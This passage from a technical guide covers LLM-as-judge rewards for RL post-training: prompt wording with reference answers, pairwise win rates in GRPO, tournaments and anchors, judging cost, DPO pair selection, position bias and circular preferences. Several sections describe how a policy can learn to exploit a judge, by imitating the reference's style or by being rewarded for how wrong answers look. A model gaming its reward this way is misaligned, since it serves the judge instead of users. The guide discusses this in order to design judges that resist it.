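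Frontier judges can also benefit, at least from better references. GPT-4o gained only 0.8 points from RefEval when it wrote the references itself. Shi and colleagues then picked 23 pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, out of the 319 in LLMBar-Adversarial. One of the researchers corrected the references for those pairs without seeing the answers or the human verdict. The next table gives accuracy on all 319 pairs.

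| Judge | Control | RefEval, original references | RefEval, 23 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

If the corrections could change only those 23 verdicts, they fixed about five or six for each judge. The selection exaggerates the benefit for GPT-4o, which could only improve because it had been wrong on all 23. It affects the other three judges less, though they may share some of GPT-4o's errors. The result suggests that practitioners with limited human time should use it on references for prompts where the judge is known to fail.

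References also helped pointwise judging, where the judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 and the higher score won. A RefEval-style prompt raised the accuracy of the 11 open judges from 67.8 to 73.6 per cent. That is still 5.5 points below pairwise RefEval, although ties on such a coarse scale may explain part of the gap.

### What each wording rewards by accident

In training, the policy adapts to whatever the judge's instructions reward, including things their writer did not intend. Suppose a user asks how to get blood out of a white cotton shirt, and the reference says to soak it in cold water and then wash it with soap. One rollout recommends dabbing the stain with hydrogen peroxide, which works. Another recommends soaking the shirt in hot water and then using soap, which sets the stain. The second rollout looks much more like the reference, and a careless judge using RefMatch could choose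 it. RefEval directs the judge to check the facts, but its fourth instruction also rewards a close match.

GPT-4o's results suggest that matching is a poor substitute for judgement when the judge is capable. Its accuracy was 86.8 per cent with the control and 84.6 per cent with RefMatch, although it had written the references itself, so they gave it no new information. The weaker open judges gained 4.0 points on average from the same prompt. Checking similarity is easier for a weak judge than assessing the answers directly, but it can distract a strong judge that could have assessed them well.

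Similarity is a better criterion when good answers should resemble the reference, as in the translation-style comparison that Sutawika and colleagues gave their judge. Even there, the reference made the judge worse at recognising sound reasoning in one test, which recombined the reasoning from correct and incorrect solutions with different final answers. When both solutions had the right final answer but only one had sound reasoning, the judge picked the sound one 77.2 per cent of the time with the reference and 81.1 per cent without it. The judge may have given less weight to the steps once both final answers matched the reference, or it may have marked down sound reasoning that differed from the reference.

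RefEval's rule against content beyond the reference stops the policy from padding its answers, which is useful because judges tend to favour length. But it also penalises a correct warning or a helpful example that the reference writer left out. A policy trained this way has little reason to write a fuller answer than the reference, even when the user would want one. The LLMBar prompt avoids this by using the instruction as the standard instead of the reference. It tells the judge that an answer should contain no more and no less than the instruction asks for.

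The RefEval prompt also describes the reference as factually correct, and the RefMatch prompt describes it as the ground truth, so neither gives the judge a reason to question a wrong reference. Lee and colleagues' tests with false references show that wording can make a judge more or less deferential, but that the effect depends on the kind of error. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, random false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37.3 points, or by 22.5 when the prompt told it to rely only on the reference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points for random false references, but reduced it from 13.0 to 8.1 for plausible ones.

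### Does a good prompt work for every judge?

The 11 open judges in these tests are old models, and current ones may need less guidance. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent reasoning models whether a proposed answer was right, given the question and the verified correct answer. The 600 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The judges averaged 96.5 per cent accuracy. Replacing a minimal prompt with a long one that included rules and examples changed accuracy by only about half a point, and lowering the reasoning effort made no measurable difference.

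That accuracy is probably a little too high, because a verdict counted as correct if at least 90 per cent of the judge configurations agreed on it. A mistake that nearly all of them made would therefore have counted as correct.

The long prompt did make the judges stricter. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3 per cent of their errors with the minimal prompt and 52.4 per cent with the long one. At 96.5 per cent accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600, so the drop is from roughly 17 wrong acceptances to 11. In pairwise judging, a general shift in strictness would matter less because it affects both answers. For tasks with a single correct answer, then, a current judge probably needs only a short prompt. These results are weak evidence about open-ended tasks, where the judge must decide which differences from the reference matter.

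Wording that works for one judge can also fail for another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies on four open judges in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 for the same material. The choice of judge explained 8.7 per cent of the variation in scores, the strategy alone 1.2 per cent, and the particular combination of judge and strategy 5.6 per cent. These judges scored one answer at a time without a reference, and most of the answers were good human-written ones, so the figures mainly show how generously the judges scored, not how accurately. They are still a good reason to test a borrowed prompt on the judge that will use it.

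### A prompt to start from

The following prompt keeps the useful parts of RefEval and RefMatch and is meant to avoid their side effects. It is a starting point for testing on a particular judge and task.

```
Decide which of two answers better serves the person who made this request.

Request: {request}
Reference answer, written separately and believed correct: {reference}
Answer A: {first rollout}
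Answer B: {second rollout}

1. List the facts, results or steps in the reference that any good answer needs.
2. Check both answers against the list. If an answer contradicts the reference,
   trust the reference unless you can point to a specific error in it.
3. An answer may take another route or add material. Credit this if it is
   correct and useful; penalise it if it is wrong or beside the point.
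4. Give no credit for sharing the reference's wording, layout, tone or length.
5. If both answers are wrong, prefer the one with more sound work in it.
6. Explain your choice briefly, then end with A, B or TIE.
```

The opening line is about quality, as in RefEval, because GPT-4o did worse when judging similarity. For a weak judge, or a task close to translation, "closer in meaning to the reference" may work better. The reference comes before the answers because the prompts with that order scored highest. "Believed correct" is weaker than "ground truth", so the judge has some room to doubt a bad reference.

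The idea of having the judge list the essentials comes from RefMatch. The list separates what a good answer needs from what the reference writer happened to include. It depends only on the request and the reference, so the judge can write it once and reuse it for every pair in the group.

How much the judge should trust the reference depends on the audit's results. If the references are reliable and the judge is weak, it is safer to drop the exception for specific errors. If the judge is often more accurate than the reference writer, you can prompt it to work out whether the reference is right.

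The instruction about other routes and added material replaces RefEval's rule against going beyond the reference. The fourth instruction is meant to keep the policy from learning to imitate the reference writer's style. Either instruction may not work, just as a judge told to ignore the order of the answers may still be influenced by it.

The fifth instruction is for groups in which every rollout is wrong. A prompt for marking single answers can leave it out. *VerifyBench* (2025), for example, tells the judge to compare only the final results and ignore any errors in the process. That works for checking an answer against a key, but not for ranking rollouts that are all wrong.

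Allowing a tie means the judge does not have to pick a winner between two equally bad answers, though it may overuse the option instead of comparing carefully. People can inspect the explanation later, but producing it takes more compute and may not improve the verdict. With the LLMBar prompt, asking for an explanation lowered the 11 open judges' average from 72.3 to 71.2 per cent. Current reasoning models work through the comparison before they reply, so they may not need to be asked for an explanation.

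The prompt deliberately includes only one reference. Shi and colleagues tried showing their judges three references at once and asking which answer was more similar to the set. On four datasets, this scored 76.2 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for RefMatch with a single reference. Using RefMatch with each reference separately and taking a majority vote scored 77.9 per cent.

To test whether the instructions work, a practitioner can take some good answers and make three edited copies of each. One copy imitates the reference's style without changing the content, another adds a correct and useful point that the reference lacks, and the third adds padding. When the judge compares each copy with the original, it should show no preference for the imitation, prefer the copy with the useful point, and reject the padded one.

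## Turning pairwise verdicts into a reward

The judge names the winner of each comparison, or calls a tie if its prompt allows one, but GRPO needs a number for every rollout. The simplest conversion is the win rate, the share of a rollout's comparisons that it wins. Sutawika and colleagues use the win rate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, but with judges that worked without reference answers.

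### From verdicts to advantages

For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes N rollouts, often eight.
2. The judge compares every pair of rollouts, reading the prompt and the reference each time. It sees each pair in both orders, to offset position bias.
3. A rollout earns 1 point from a pair if it wins in both orders, half a point if it wins in one, and nothing if it loses in both.
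4. The rollout's reward is its total points divided by N − 1, the number of its opponents.
5. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives the advantage. Sutawika and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, so they skip the division by the standard deviation.
6. The optimiser uses the advantages to update the policy.

As a formula, with P(i, j) for the points that rollout i earns against rollout j, the reward is

rᵢ = [sum of P(i, j) over all j ≠ i] / (N − 1)

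Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a physics problem and all four final answers are wrong. Attempt A sets up the right equation and slips in the last line. B drops a term halfway through, C starts from the right principle and then abandons it, and D misreads the question. A judge with a worked solution in front of it might give these points, with each row showing what one attempt earned against the others:

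| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Reward | Advantage | Divided by SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.83 | +0.33 | +1.07 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.53 |
| C | ½ | 0 | – | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | −0.50 | −1.60 |

The optimiser would reinforce A most and B a little, leave C alone, and make D less likely. The judge preferred A to C in one order and C to A in the other, so A lost half a point. Its reward would otherwise have been 1.

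### Why the average is always one half

The four rewards in the table average 0.5, and so do the rewards in any other group. Each pair hands out exactly one point, however the two rollouts split it. A group of N has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the rollouts earn N(N − 1)/2 points between them. Dividing by N − 1 makes the rewards add up to N/2, and the mean of N rewards is therefore 1/2. (Liu and colleagues describe the average as always zero, which is true only after GRPO has subtracted the mean.)

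The reward therefore doesn't measure absolute quality. A group of eight answers averages 0.5 whether they are all excellent or all terrible, so a plot of the mean reward stays flat even as the policy improves or gets worse. Tracking progress requires comparing the policy with a fixed baseline. Liu and colleagues compared their policy with GPT-4o on validation prompts.

The spread of the rewards is also a poor measure of how much the rollouts differ in quality. If the judge ranks eight rollouts without contradicting itself, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The standard deviation is then 0.33, whether the rollouts differ a lot or hardly at all. If the judge instead picked every verdict at random, the standard deviation would typically be about 0.13. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it would scale this noise up to the same size as a real ranking. Dr. GRPO skips that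 division and would leave the noise at about 40 per cent of the size of a real ranking, which is a good reason to prefer it with this reward.

### Adding a correctness check

When a program can check the final answer, the reward can combine that check with the win rate. Sutawika and colleagues add the win rate to three rewards, each 0 or 1, for a correct answer, the required format and the right language.

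If a correct and an incorrect rollout score the same on format and language, the incorrect one can never get the higher reward, whatever the judge's verdicts. Leaving out the terms they share, the correct rollout gets 1 plus its win rate, for a total of at least 1, while the incorrect one gets only its win rate, which is at most 1. They tie only if the correct rollout loses every comparison and the incorrect one wins every comparison.

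This guarantee depends on the weights. If the win rate counted double, an incorrect rollout with a win rate of 0.9 would score 1.8, while a correct one with a win rate of 0.3 would score only 1.6. The guarantee can also fail when the other terms differ. If format is equal, a correct solution in the wrong language with a win rate of 0.2 scores 1.2, while a wrong solution in the right language with a win rate of 0.6 scores 1.6.

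Even when the guarantee holds, training can still reinforce wrong answers. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct and the judge ranks it first. The mean reward is 1/8 + 1/2, or 0.625. The best wrong rollout wins six of its seven comparisons, for a reward of 0.86 and an advantage of +0.23, and the second-best wrong rollout is also slightly above the mean. With the checker alone, all seven wrong rollouts would have had an advantage of −0.125. The method is meant to reinforce near misses, but if the judge ranks these two highly only for their appearance, the policy learns a bad habit that the checker would have discouraged. Once two or more rollouts are correct and the judge ranks them on top, every wrong rollout falls below the mean.

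### Choosing the opponent

Comparing every pair is thorough but takes many judge calls, and several alternatives take fewer. The table gives the number of calls for each method. The last column shows when all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from in that group.

| Opponent | Calls for N = 8 | Calls in general | When all rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
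| Every other rollout, both orders | 56 | N(N − 1) | All rollouts win equally often |
| One random rollout (the pivot), both orders | 14 | 2(N − 1) | Every rollout ties with the pivot |
| A fixed anchor, one order | 8 | N | The judge rates every rollout the same against the anchor |
| The reference, one order | 8 | N | Every rollout loses, or every rollout wins |
| Knockout tournament, played M times | 7M | (N − 1)M | Only if the points even out over several tournaments |

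**A random pivot.** Aggarwal and colleagues use a pivot as a shared opponent for the rollouts. They argue that this gives more consistent rewards than the same number of random pairings, because random pairing would give some rollouts harder opponents than others.

A pivot works less well with plain win-or-lose verdicts, because a rollout's reward can then only be 0, ½ or 1. The pivot has a one in four chance of being the best or worst of the eight rollouts, in which case a consistent judge gives the other seven identical rewards. Aggarwal and colleagues get finer rewards by having the judge score both rollouts from 0 to 10 in each comparison. The pivot's own reward is the average of its scores.

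**Comparing rollouts with the reference.** In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one baseline compares each rollout with a reference answer written by GPT-4o. The reward is 1 if the judge prefers the rollout and 0 otherwise. The judge's prompt always puts the reference second and describes it as a high-quality answer.

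When every rollout is worse than the reference, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If each rollout has a 10 per cent chance of beating the reference, 43 per cent of groups of eight will be all losses. The figure is higher when difficulty varies between prompts. If the chance is 20 per cent on half the prompts and zero on the rest, the average is still 10 per cent, but 58 per cent of groups are all losses. A privileged pairwise judge would still rank the rollouts in those groups.

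In Huang and colleagues' method, the judge also writes a critique of each failed rollout, and the policy uses the critiques and the failed attempts to write improved answers. If every rollout in a group fails, one successful rewrite replaces a failed rollout. They report that this cut the number of all-zero groups by about a third.

The rewards are also all equal when the policy becomes better than the reference, because every rollout then wins. Comparing rollouts with each other avoids both problems, because the answers each rollout is compared with improve along with the policy.

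**A fixed anchor.** An anchor is a fixed answer that the judge compares with every rollout in a group. It need not be especially good. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of training with one. The company used anchors to make Beam, a large open-weight model, more helpful in conversation. The prompts were public questions asking for general knowledge or advice.

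The anchors came from several models, which the company does not name. It ranked the models in a fixed order of priority and, for each prompt, kept the first answer that passed checks on its factual claims and on whether it was up to date. It dropped the 2.6 per cent of prompts where no answer passed. Like a reference answer, the anchor has passed a factual check, but the judge treats it as a competing answer and has to assess correctness itself.

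The judge compared each rollout's final answer with the anchor on nine attributes: safety, correctness, following explicit constraints, understanding what the user wants, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. It then picked one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which became a reward between 0 and 1. Rollouts are less likely to get equal rewards with five levels than with only a win or a loss, because a narrow loss scores differently from a heavy one.

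A single reward makes sense only if the nine attributes mostly rise and fall together. Reflection AI found one dominant quality factor in human ratings that correlated at 0.95 with people's overall preferences. But the attributes' weights changed during training. Coverage mattered most to raters for early, weaker versions of the model, and focus mattered more later. The company collected new ratings every two weeks to keep its judges in line with human preferences.

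Unlike win rates, rewards based on an anchor can rise on average as the policy improves, but someone has to choose how hard the anchor is to beat. When the anchors were too easy, the rewards were already near their maximum at the start of training. Answers from mid-sized models were hard enough to beat at first but too easy by the end. A long run may therefore need stronger anchors partway through, and rewards from before and after each change aren't comparable.

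**Tournaments.** *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout tournament. In its simplest version, it pairs the eight rollouts at random, and the winners advance until one is left. A single tournament takes seven matches. Each win earns a point, so the winner gets 3 points, the other finalist 2, each losing semi-finalist 1 and the rest 0.

A single tournament ranks rollouts crudely. The second-best rollout has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it scores no more than the worst. Yang and colleagues reduce the role of luck by repeating the tournament with new pairings and adding up the points. They then rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Like win rates, these rewards are only relative, so Yang and colleagues track progress with a separate benchmark.

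Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to write research reports using web searches. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used a list of criteria for each prompt and had no reference answer. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks. The model scored 32.1 on it before training. The all-pairs method follows an earlier system, ArenaRL, and here the judge saw each pair once.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Training hours | Score after first epoch | Score after second epoch |
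|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues highlight the run with three tournaments, which beat all pairs by 6 points after the first epoch with a quarter fewer calls. But that run had the lowest score of the four tournament settings after the second epoch, and each figure comes from a single training run. Averaged over all five settings, including one with eight tournaments, knockout tournaments beat all pairs by about 1.5 points after each epoch, which is too small a difference to be conclusive when runs vary so much. The model that scored the reports was also the training judge, so some of the gains may reflect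 that model's biases. Tournaments look like a reasonable way to reduce calls, but there is no good evidence that they train a better policy than all pairs.

### What judging costs

Sutawika and colleagues trained for 500 steps with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Comparing all pairs in both orders takes 56 judge calls per prompt, or 896,000 for the whole run, whereas scoring each rollout once would take 128,000. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts raises the calls per prompt from 56 to 240 for all pairs, but only from 14 to 30 when the other rollouts are each compared with a single pivot.

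Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware, so they kept their pairwise experiments small. Their pointwise runs took about 120 hours for 1,200 steps, using 32 GPUs for training and another 32 for the judge when it was a reasoning model. A pairwise run of the same length would take about a month.

However, the number of calls is only a rough guide to the time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a single tournament needed one call fewer per prompt than pointwise scoring but took five times as long. Each further tournament added seven calls per prompt but only about four and a half hours, so most of the extra time did not come from the number of calls. Pairwise prompts are longer because they contain two reports, and later rounds have to wait for earlier ones. The policies may also have learned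 to write longer reports or search more. A short trial run on the actual hardware is a better way to set a budget than counting calls.

Where a checker exists, using the judge only on groups that the checker marks all wrong or all right could reduce the number of judge calls. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44 per cent of groups of eight in Big-Math are of this kind, so the number of calls would fall by more than half. This would lose the judge's ranking within the mixed groups, but the checker already provides a signal there.

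### Is comparing better than scoring?

Pairwise judging is worth the extra compute only if it works better than having the judge score each rollout alone. Reflection AI tried two alternatives to its five levels and found both worse. One was pointwise scoring, where each group's scores covered only about a quarter of the available range. Dividing by the standard deviation would spread the scores out again but also magnify any random error in them.

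The other alternative used preference logits, the numbers from which the judge model calculates each verdict's probability. These gave rewards close to the maximum for answers that were only slightly better than the anchor, or no better at all. A likely reason is that a verdict's probability reflects how sure the judge is rather than how large the difference is, and a judge can be almost certain that one answer is very slightly better. With the five levels, the judge rates the size of the difference directly.

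In their work on open-ended chat, Aggarwal and colleagues had the judge score rollouts singly, in pairs, or in longer lists. For pairs, they tried both comparing each rollout with a pivot and comparing every combination. On the harder prompts of their benchmarks, the policy did better the more comparisons the judge made. On the other prompts, pairs were about as good as lists. So the extra calls seem to help mainly on hard prompts. These judges had no reference answer. A reference may narrow the gap between scoring rollouts singly and comparing them, because it gives a pointwise judge something to compare each rollout with.

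Huang and colleagues trained two models with the reference as opponent and with two kinds of pointwise score. The figures are averages over several chat and writing benchmarks.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 with criteria for each prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Win or loss against the reference | 39.9 | 67.0 |

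Comparison with the reference beat plain scoring by about 4 points on both models, but it was no better than scoring with written criteria. Plain scoring may have done badly because the judge had no standard to apply, which either a reference or a list of criteria can supply. GPT-4o both wrote the references and judged the benchmarks, which may have favoured the policies trained against its answers.

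Pointwise scoring can even beat pairwise judging if the pointwise judge has better tools. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for at least 15 uses of the letter p. A pointwise judge wrote a one-line program to count them, found 16 in the first answer and 13 in the second, and favoured the first in all six runs. A pairwise judge without tools chose the second every time, whichever order the answers appeared in. Policies also trained better on the pointwise judge's rewards than on pairwise rewards. But the two judges differed in tools as well as format, and a pairwise judge could run the same program.

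*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more general argument for scoring. If a judge records which criteria each answer meets, people can work out from the records which answer is better, but they can't work out from a verdict alone which criteria the loser failed. The records therefore help when someone has to find out why training went wrong. But the argument assumes that the criteria cover everything that matters. Two wrong solutions may fail the same criteria even though one is much closer to being right, and a judge that reads them side by side can still recognize which one is closer.

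For a task with a reference, a sensible first trial is to compare pointwise scoring against the reference with pairwise judging against a pivot. Pointwise scoring takes 8 calls per prompt and pivot judging takes 14, both far fewer than the 56 needed for all pairs. If many groups get identical or nearly identical pointwise scores, pairwise judging can add information about which responses are better.

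### Choosing pairs for DPO

Win rates also make it easy to select the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. Five candidates form ten pairs, so the judge makes ten comparisons, or 20 if it sees each pair in both orders. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected one. In the physics example, these would be A and D.

Training then minimises the following loss, where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting policy gave it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

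loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

The loss falls as the policy makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start of training. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to that change.

Using only the best and worst of the five candidates makes the labels fairly robust. Each candidate's rank depends on four comparisons, so one wrong verdict will seldom turn the worst candidate into the best. However, this leaves out the three candidates in the middle. Training on all ten pairs would include them, but also the close calls, on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. DPO also ignores the margin, so a chosen answer that won all four comparisons counts the same as one that won three.

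Having the policy write all its candidates before training mainly saves compute, because the judge goes through each prompt only once, however many times training repeats the data. In GRPO, the policy writes new rollouts at every step, and the judge has to compare them all. The advantage of new rollouts is that they show the policy's current mistakes rather than only those it made before training.

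## Correcting for answer order and circular preferences

A win rate is a fair reward only if each verdict depends solely on the two answers. But many judges choose differently when the two answers swap places, which is called position bias. A judge's preferences can also be intransitive. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case its verdicts give no consistent ranking of the three.

### How often the order decides the verdict

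In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most favoured the first answer. The test was hard because GPT-3.5 had written both answers to each question. A judge faces much the same situation in training, since all the rollouts in a group come from one policy.

Later judges still have the problem. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave four small open models each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows the share of pairs for which the winner changed. JudgeBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

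| Judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

These flips were due to answer order, not random variation. On 100 of the pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47.

Larger judges can be just as sensitive to answer order when the answers are close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between summaries of the same news article, all cut to about the same length. The share of verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped ranged from 24 per cent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, and also depended on the prompt's layout.

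None of these is a current frontier model, and a stronger judge may flip less often. But the bias varies a lot even among fairly recent models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's comparisons of summaries and 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In 794 of those 908 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one case it chose whichever came first.

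A judge's favoured position can also change from one setup to another. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Prompt layout may be part of the reason. Zarei and colleagues found that judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 times as likely to stick with the first position as with the second when the article came first, and 3.6 times as likely to stick with the second when the article came last. The pattern held in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

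The prompts that scored best in the tests by Shi and colleagues put the reference directly before the first of the two answers being compared, which may give that answer an advantage. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

### Judging both orders

The standard correction is to judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, as in the training step described earlier. If the two verdicts differ, each rollout gets half a point.

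Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. When it judges each pair in both orders, each answer wins once, so every pair ends in a tie. All eight rollouts in the group then have a win rate of ½, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing. The correction removes the bias, but this judge's verdicts contain no other information, and judging both orders takes 56 calls instead of 28.

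Most judges are somewhere in between. In a simple model, the judge perceives the difference in quality between two answers but adds a bonus to whichever comes first. If the difference is larger than the bonus, the better answer wins in both orders. If it is smaller, whichever answer comes first wins each time, and the two verdicts average to a tie. Averaging therefore stops the judge from ranking close answers by position, but it doesn't help the judge tell which one is better.

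Treating a flip as a tie loses little information. For the four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested, the verdict in the original order was right on only 47 to 51 per cent of the pairs where the verdict flipped. This figure almost has to be near 50, because the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other on each such pair. On the pairs where the verdict did not flip, the judges were right 60 to 69 per cent of the time, so a consistent verdict is more trustworthy but can still easily be wrong.

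Letting the judge declare a tie can also reduce flips. When Zarei and colleagues combined a tie option with a prompt that made the judge reflect on each criterion separately, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 per cent in all eight settings. The benefit for training is smaller than this suggests, because two ties give each rollout half a point, the same as a flip does after averaging. A tie option is more useful when the judge sees each pair only once.

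A tie option can also increase position bias, as it did in the tests that Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The evidence on step-by-step reasoning is mixed too. The same paper found that it reduced position bias, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders when the judge did not reason first.

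### Judging each pair once

Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many calls as judging both orders. The reward is the same on average but has more noise, because a pair that would have been a tie now gives a full point to one rollout by chance.

The judge that always picks the first answer provides no information about quality, so the rewards in a group of eight should all be equal. The table gives their actual standard deviation, which measures how much noise each method fails to remove.

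| Order of the answers | Judge calls | Standard deviation of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders, averaged | 56 | 0 |
| Random for each pair | 28 | about 0.19 |
| The rollout sampled earlier always comes first | 28 | 0.33 |
| Each rollout comes first in three or four of its seven comparisons | 28 | 0.07 |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make in code because a loop over all pairs naturally puts the lower-numbered rollout first. This mistake produces as wide a spread as a perfectly consistent ranking would.

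The method in the last row improves on random order with little extra effort. With an odd number of rollouts, each rollout can come first in exactly half of its comparisons, and the standard deviation for this judge falls to zero. With eight rollouts, a small imbalance remains. It matters mainly under standard GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it.

Judging the second order only when the verdict is likely to flip would also save calls. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip 62 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. They did not measure how many calls this would save, and the method works only with models whose activations are accessible.

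Training can also teach the judge itself to ignore answer order. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of judgements, one of which was swayed by order, length or formatting. The full training raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human verdicts from 69.6 to 76.8 per cent on one test set. Most of that gain came from other stages, since leaving this one out lowered agreement only to 75.7 per cent. Agreement measures sensitivity to order only indirectly, because a judge can become less sensitive without agreeing with people more often.

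### Keeping the order fixed for each prompt

Reflection AI uses a different correction for Beam, which compares every rollout with the same anchor. For each prompt, either the rollout always comes first or the anchor always does.

This works because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Let sᵢ be the score that rollout i would get from an unbiased judge, and let b be the bonus for its position. The bonus is the same for every rollout in the group, so

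rᵢ = sᵢ + b

rᵢ − mean(r) = (sᵢ + b) − (mean(s) + b) = sᵢ − mean(s)

The advantage no longer contains b. Adding the same constant to all the rewards doesn't change their standard deviation, so the bias also cancels if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the order varied from rollout to rollout, only some would get the bonus, and the bias would remain as noise.

The cancellation can fail if the bonus pushes scores to the end of the scale. Beam's judge has five levels between 0 and 1. The example below assumes they are evenly spaced and adds a bonus of one or two levels.

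| Unbiased score | Advantage | Score with +0.25 | Advantage | Score with +0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.38 | 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.5 | −0.31 |
| 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | 0.75 | +0.13 | 1 | +0.19 |
| 0.75 | +0.38 | 1 | +0.38 | 1 | +0.19 |

The smaller bonus leaves the advantages unchanged. With the larger one, the best rollout would score 1.25, which the scale doesn't allow, so it ties with the second best. In the extreme case of win-or-lose verdicts, if the position bonus makes every rollout beat the anchor, all the rewards are 1 and the group has no signal.

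The bias also has to be the same size for every rollout, which is doubtful. Xu and colleagues found that judges were generally less sensitive to order when the two models they compared differed more in performance. A rollout about as good as the anchor might therefore get the full bonus, while a clearly better one gets none. If their unbiased scores were 0.5 and 0.75, a bonus of 0.25 for the first alone would make them equal.

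Fixing the order works less well with a pivot, because the pivot is one of the rollouts. If it always comes second, only the other seven get the bonus for coming first. A fixed order works even less well when all pairs are compared, because no arrangement can put every rollout first in all its comparisons. Both methods require judging each pair in both orders or balancing how often each rollout comes first.

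### When preferences form a cycle

Position bias can produce circular preferences on its own. If a judge always picks the first answer, and the prompts put A before B, B before C and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge without position bias can also produce cycles if it gives weight to a different quality in each comparison. It may prefer A to B for its reasoning, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its completeness.

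Suppose a fourth rollout, D, loses to all three:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | −1/2 |

No set of scores can reproduce circular verdicts, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, so A's score would have to be higher than itself. The scores from a reward model trained on such verdicts will therefore fail to match at least one of them, and small accidents in the data can determine which.

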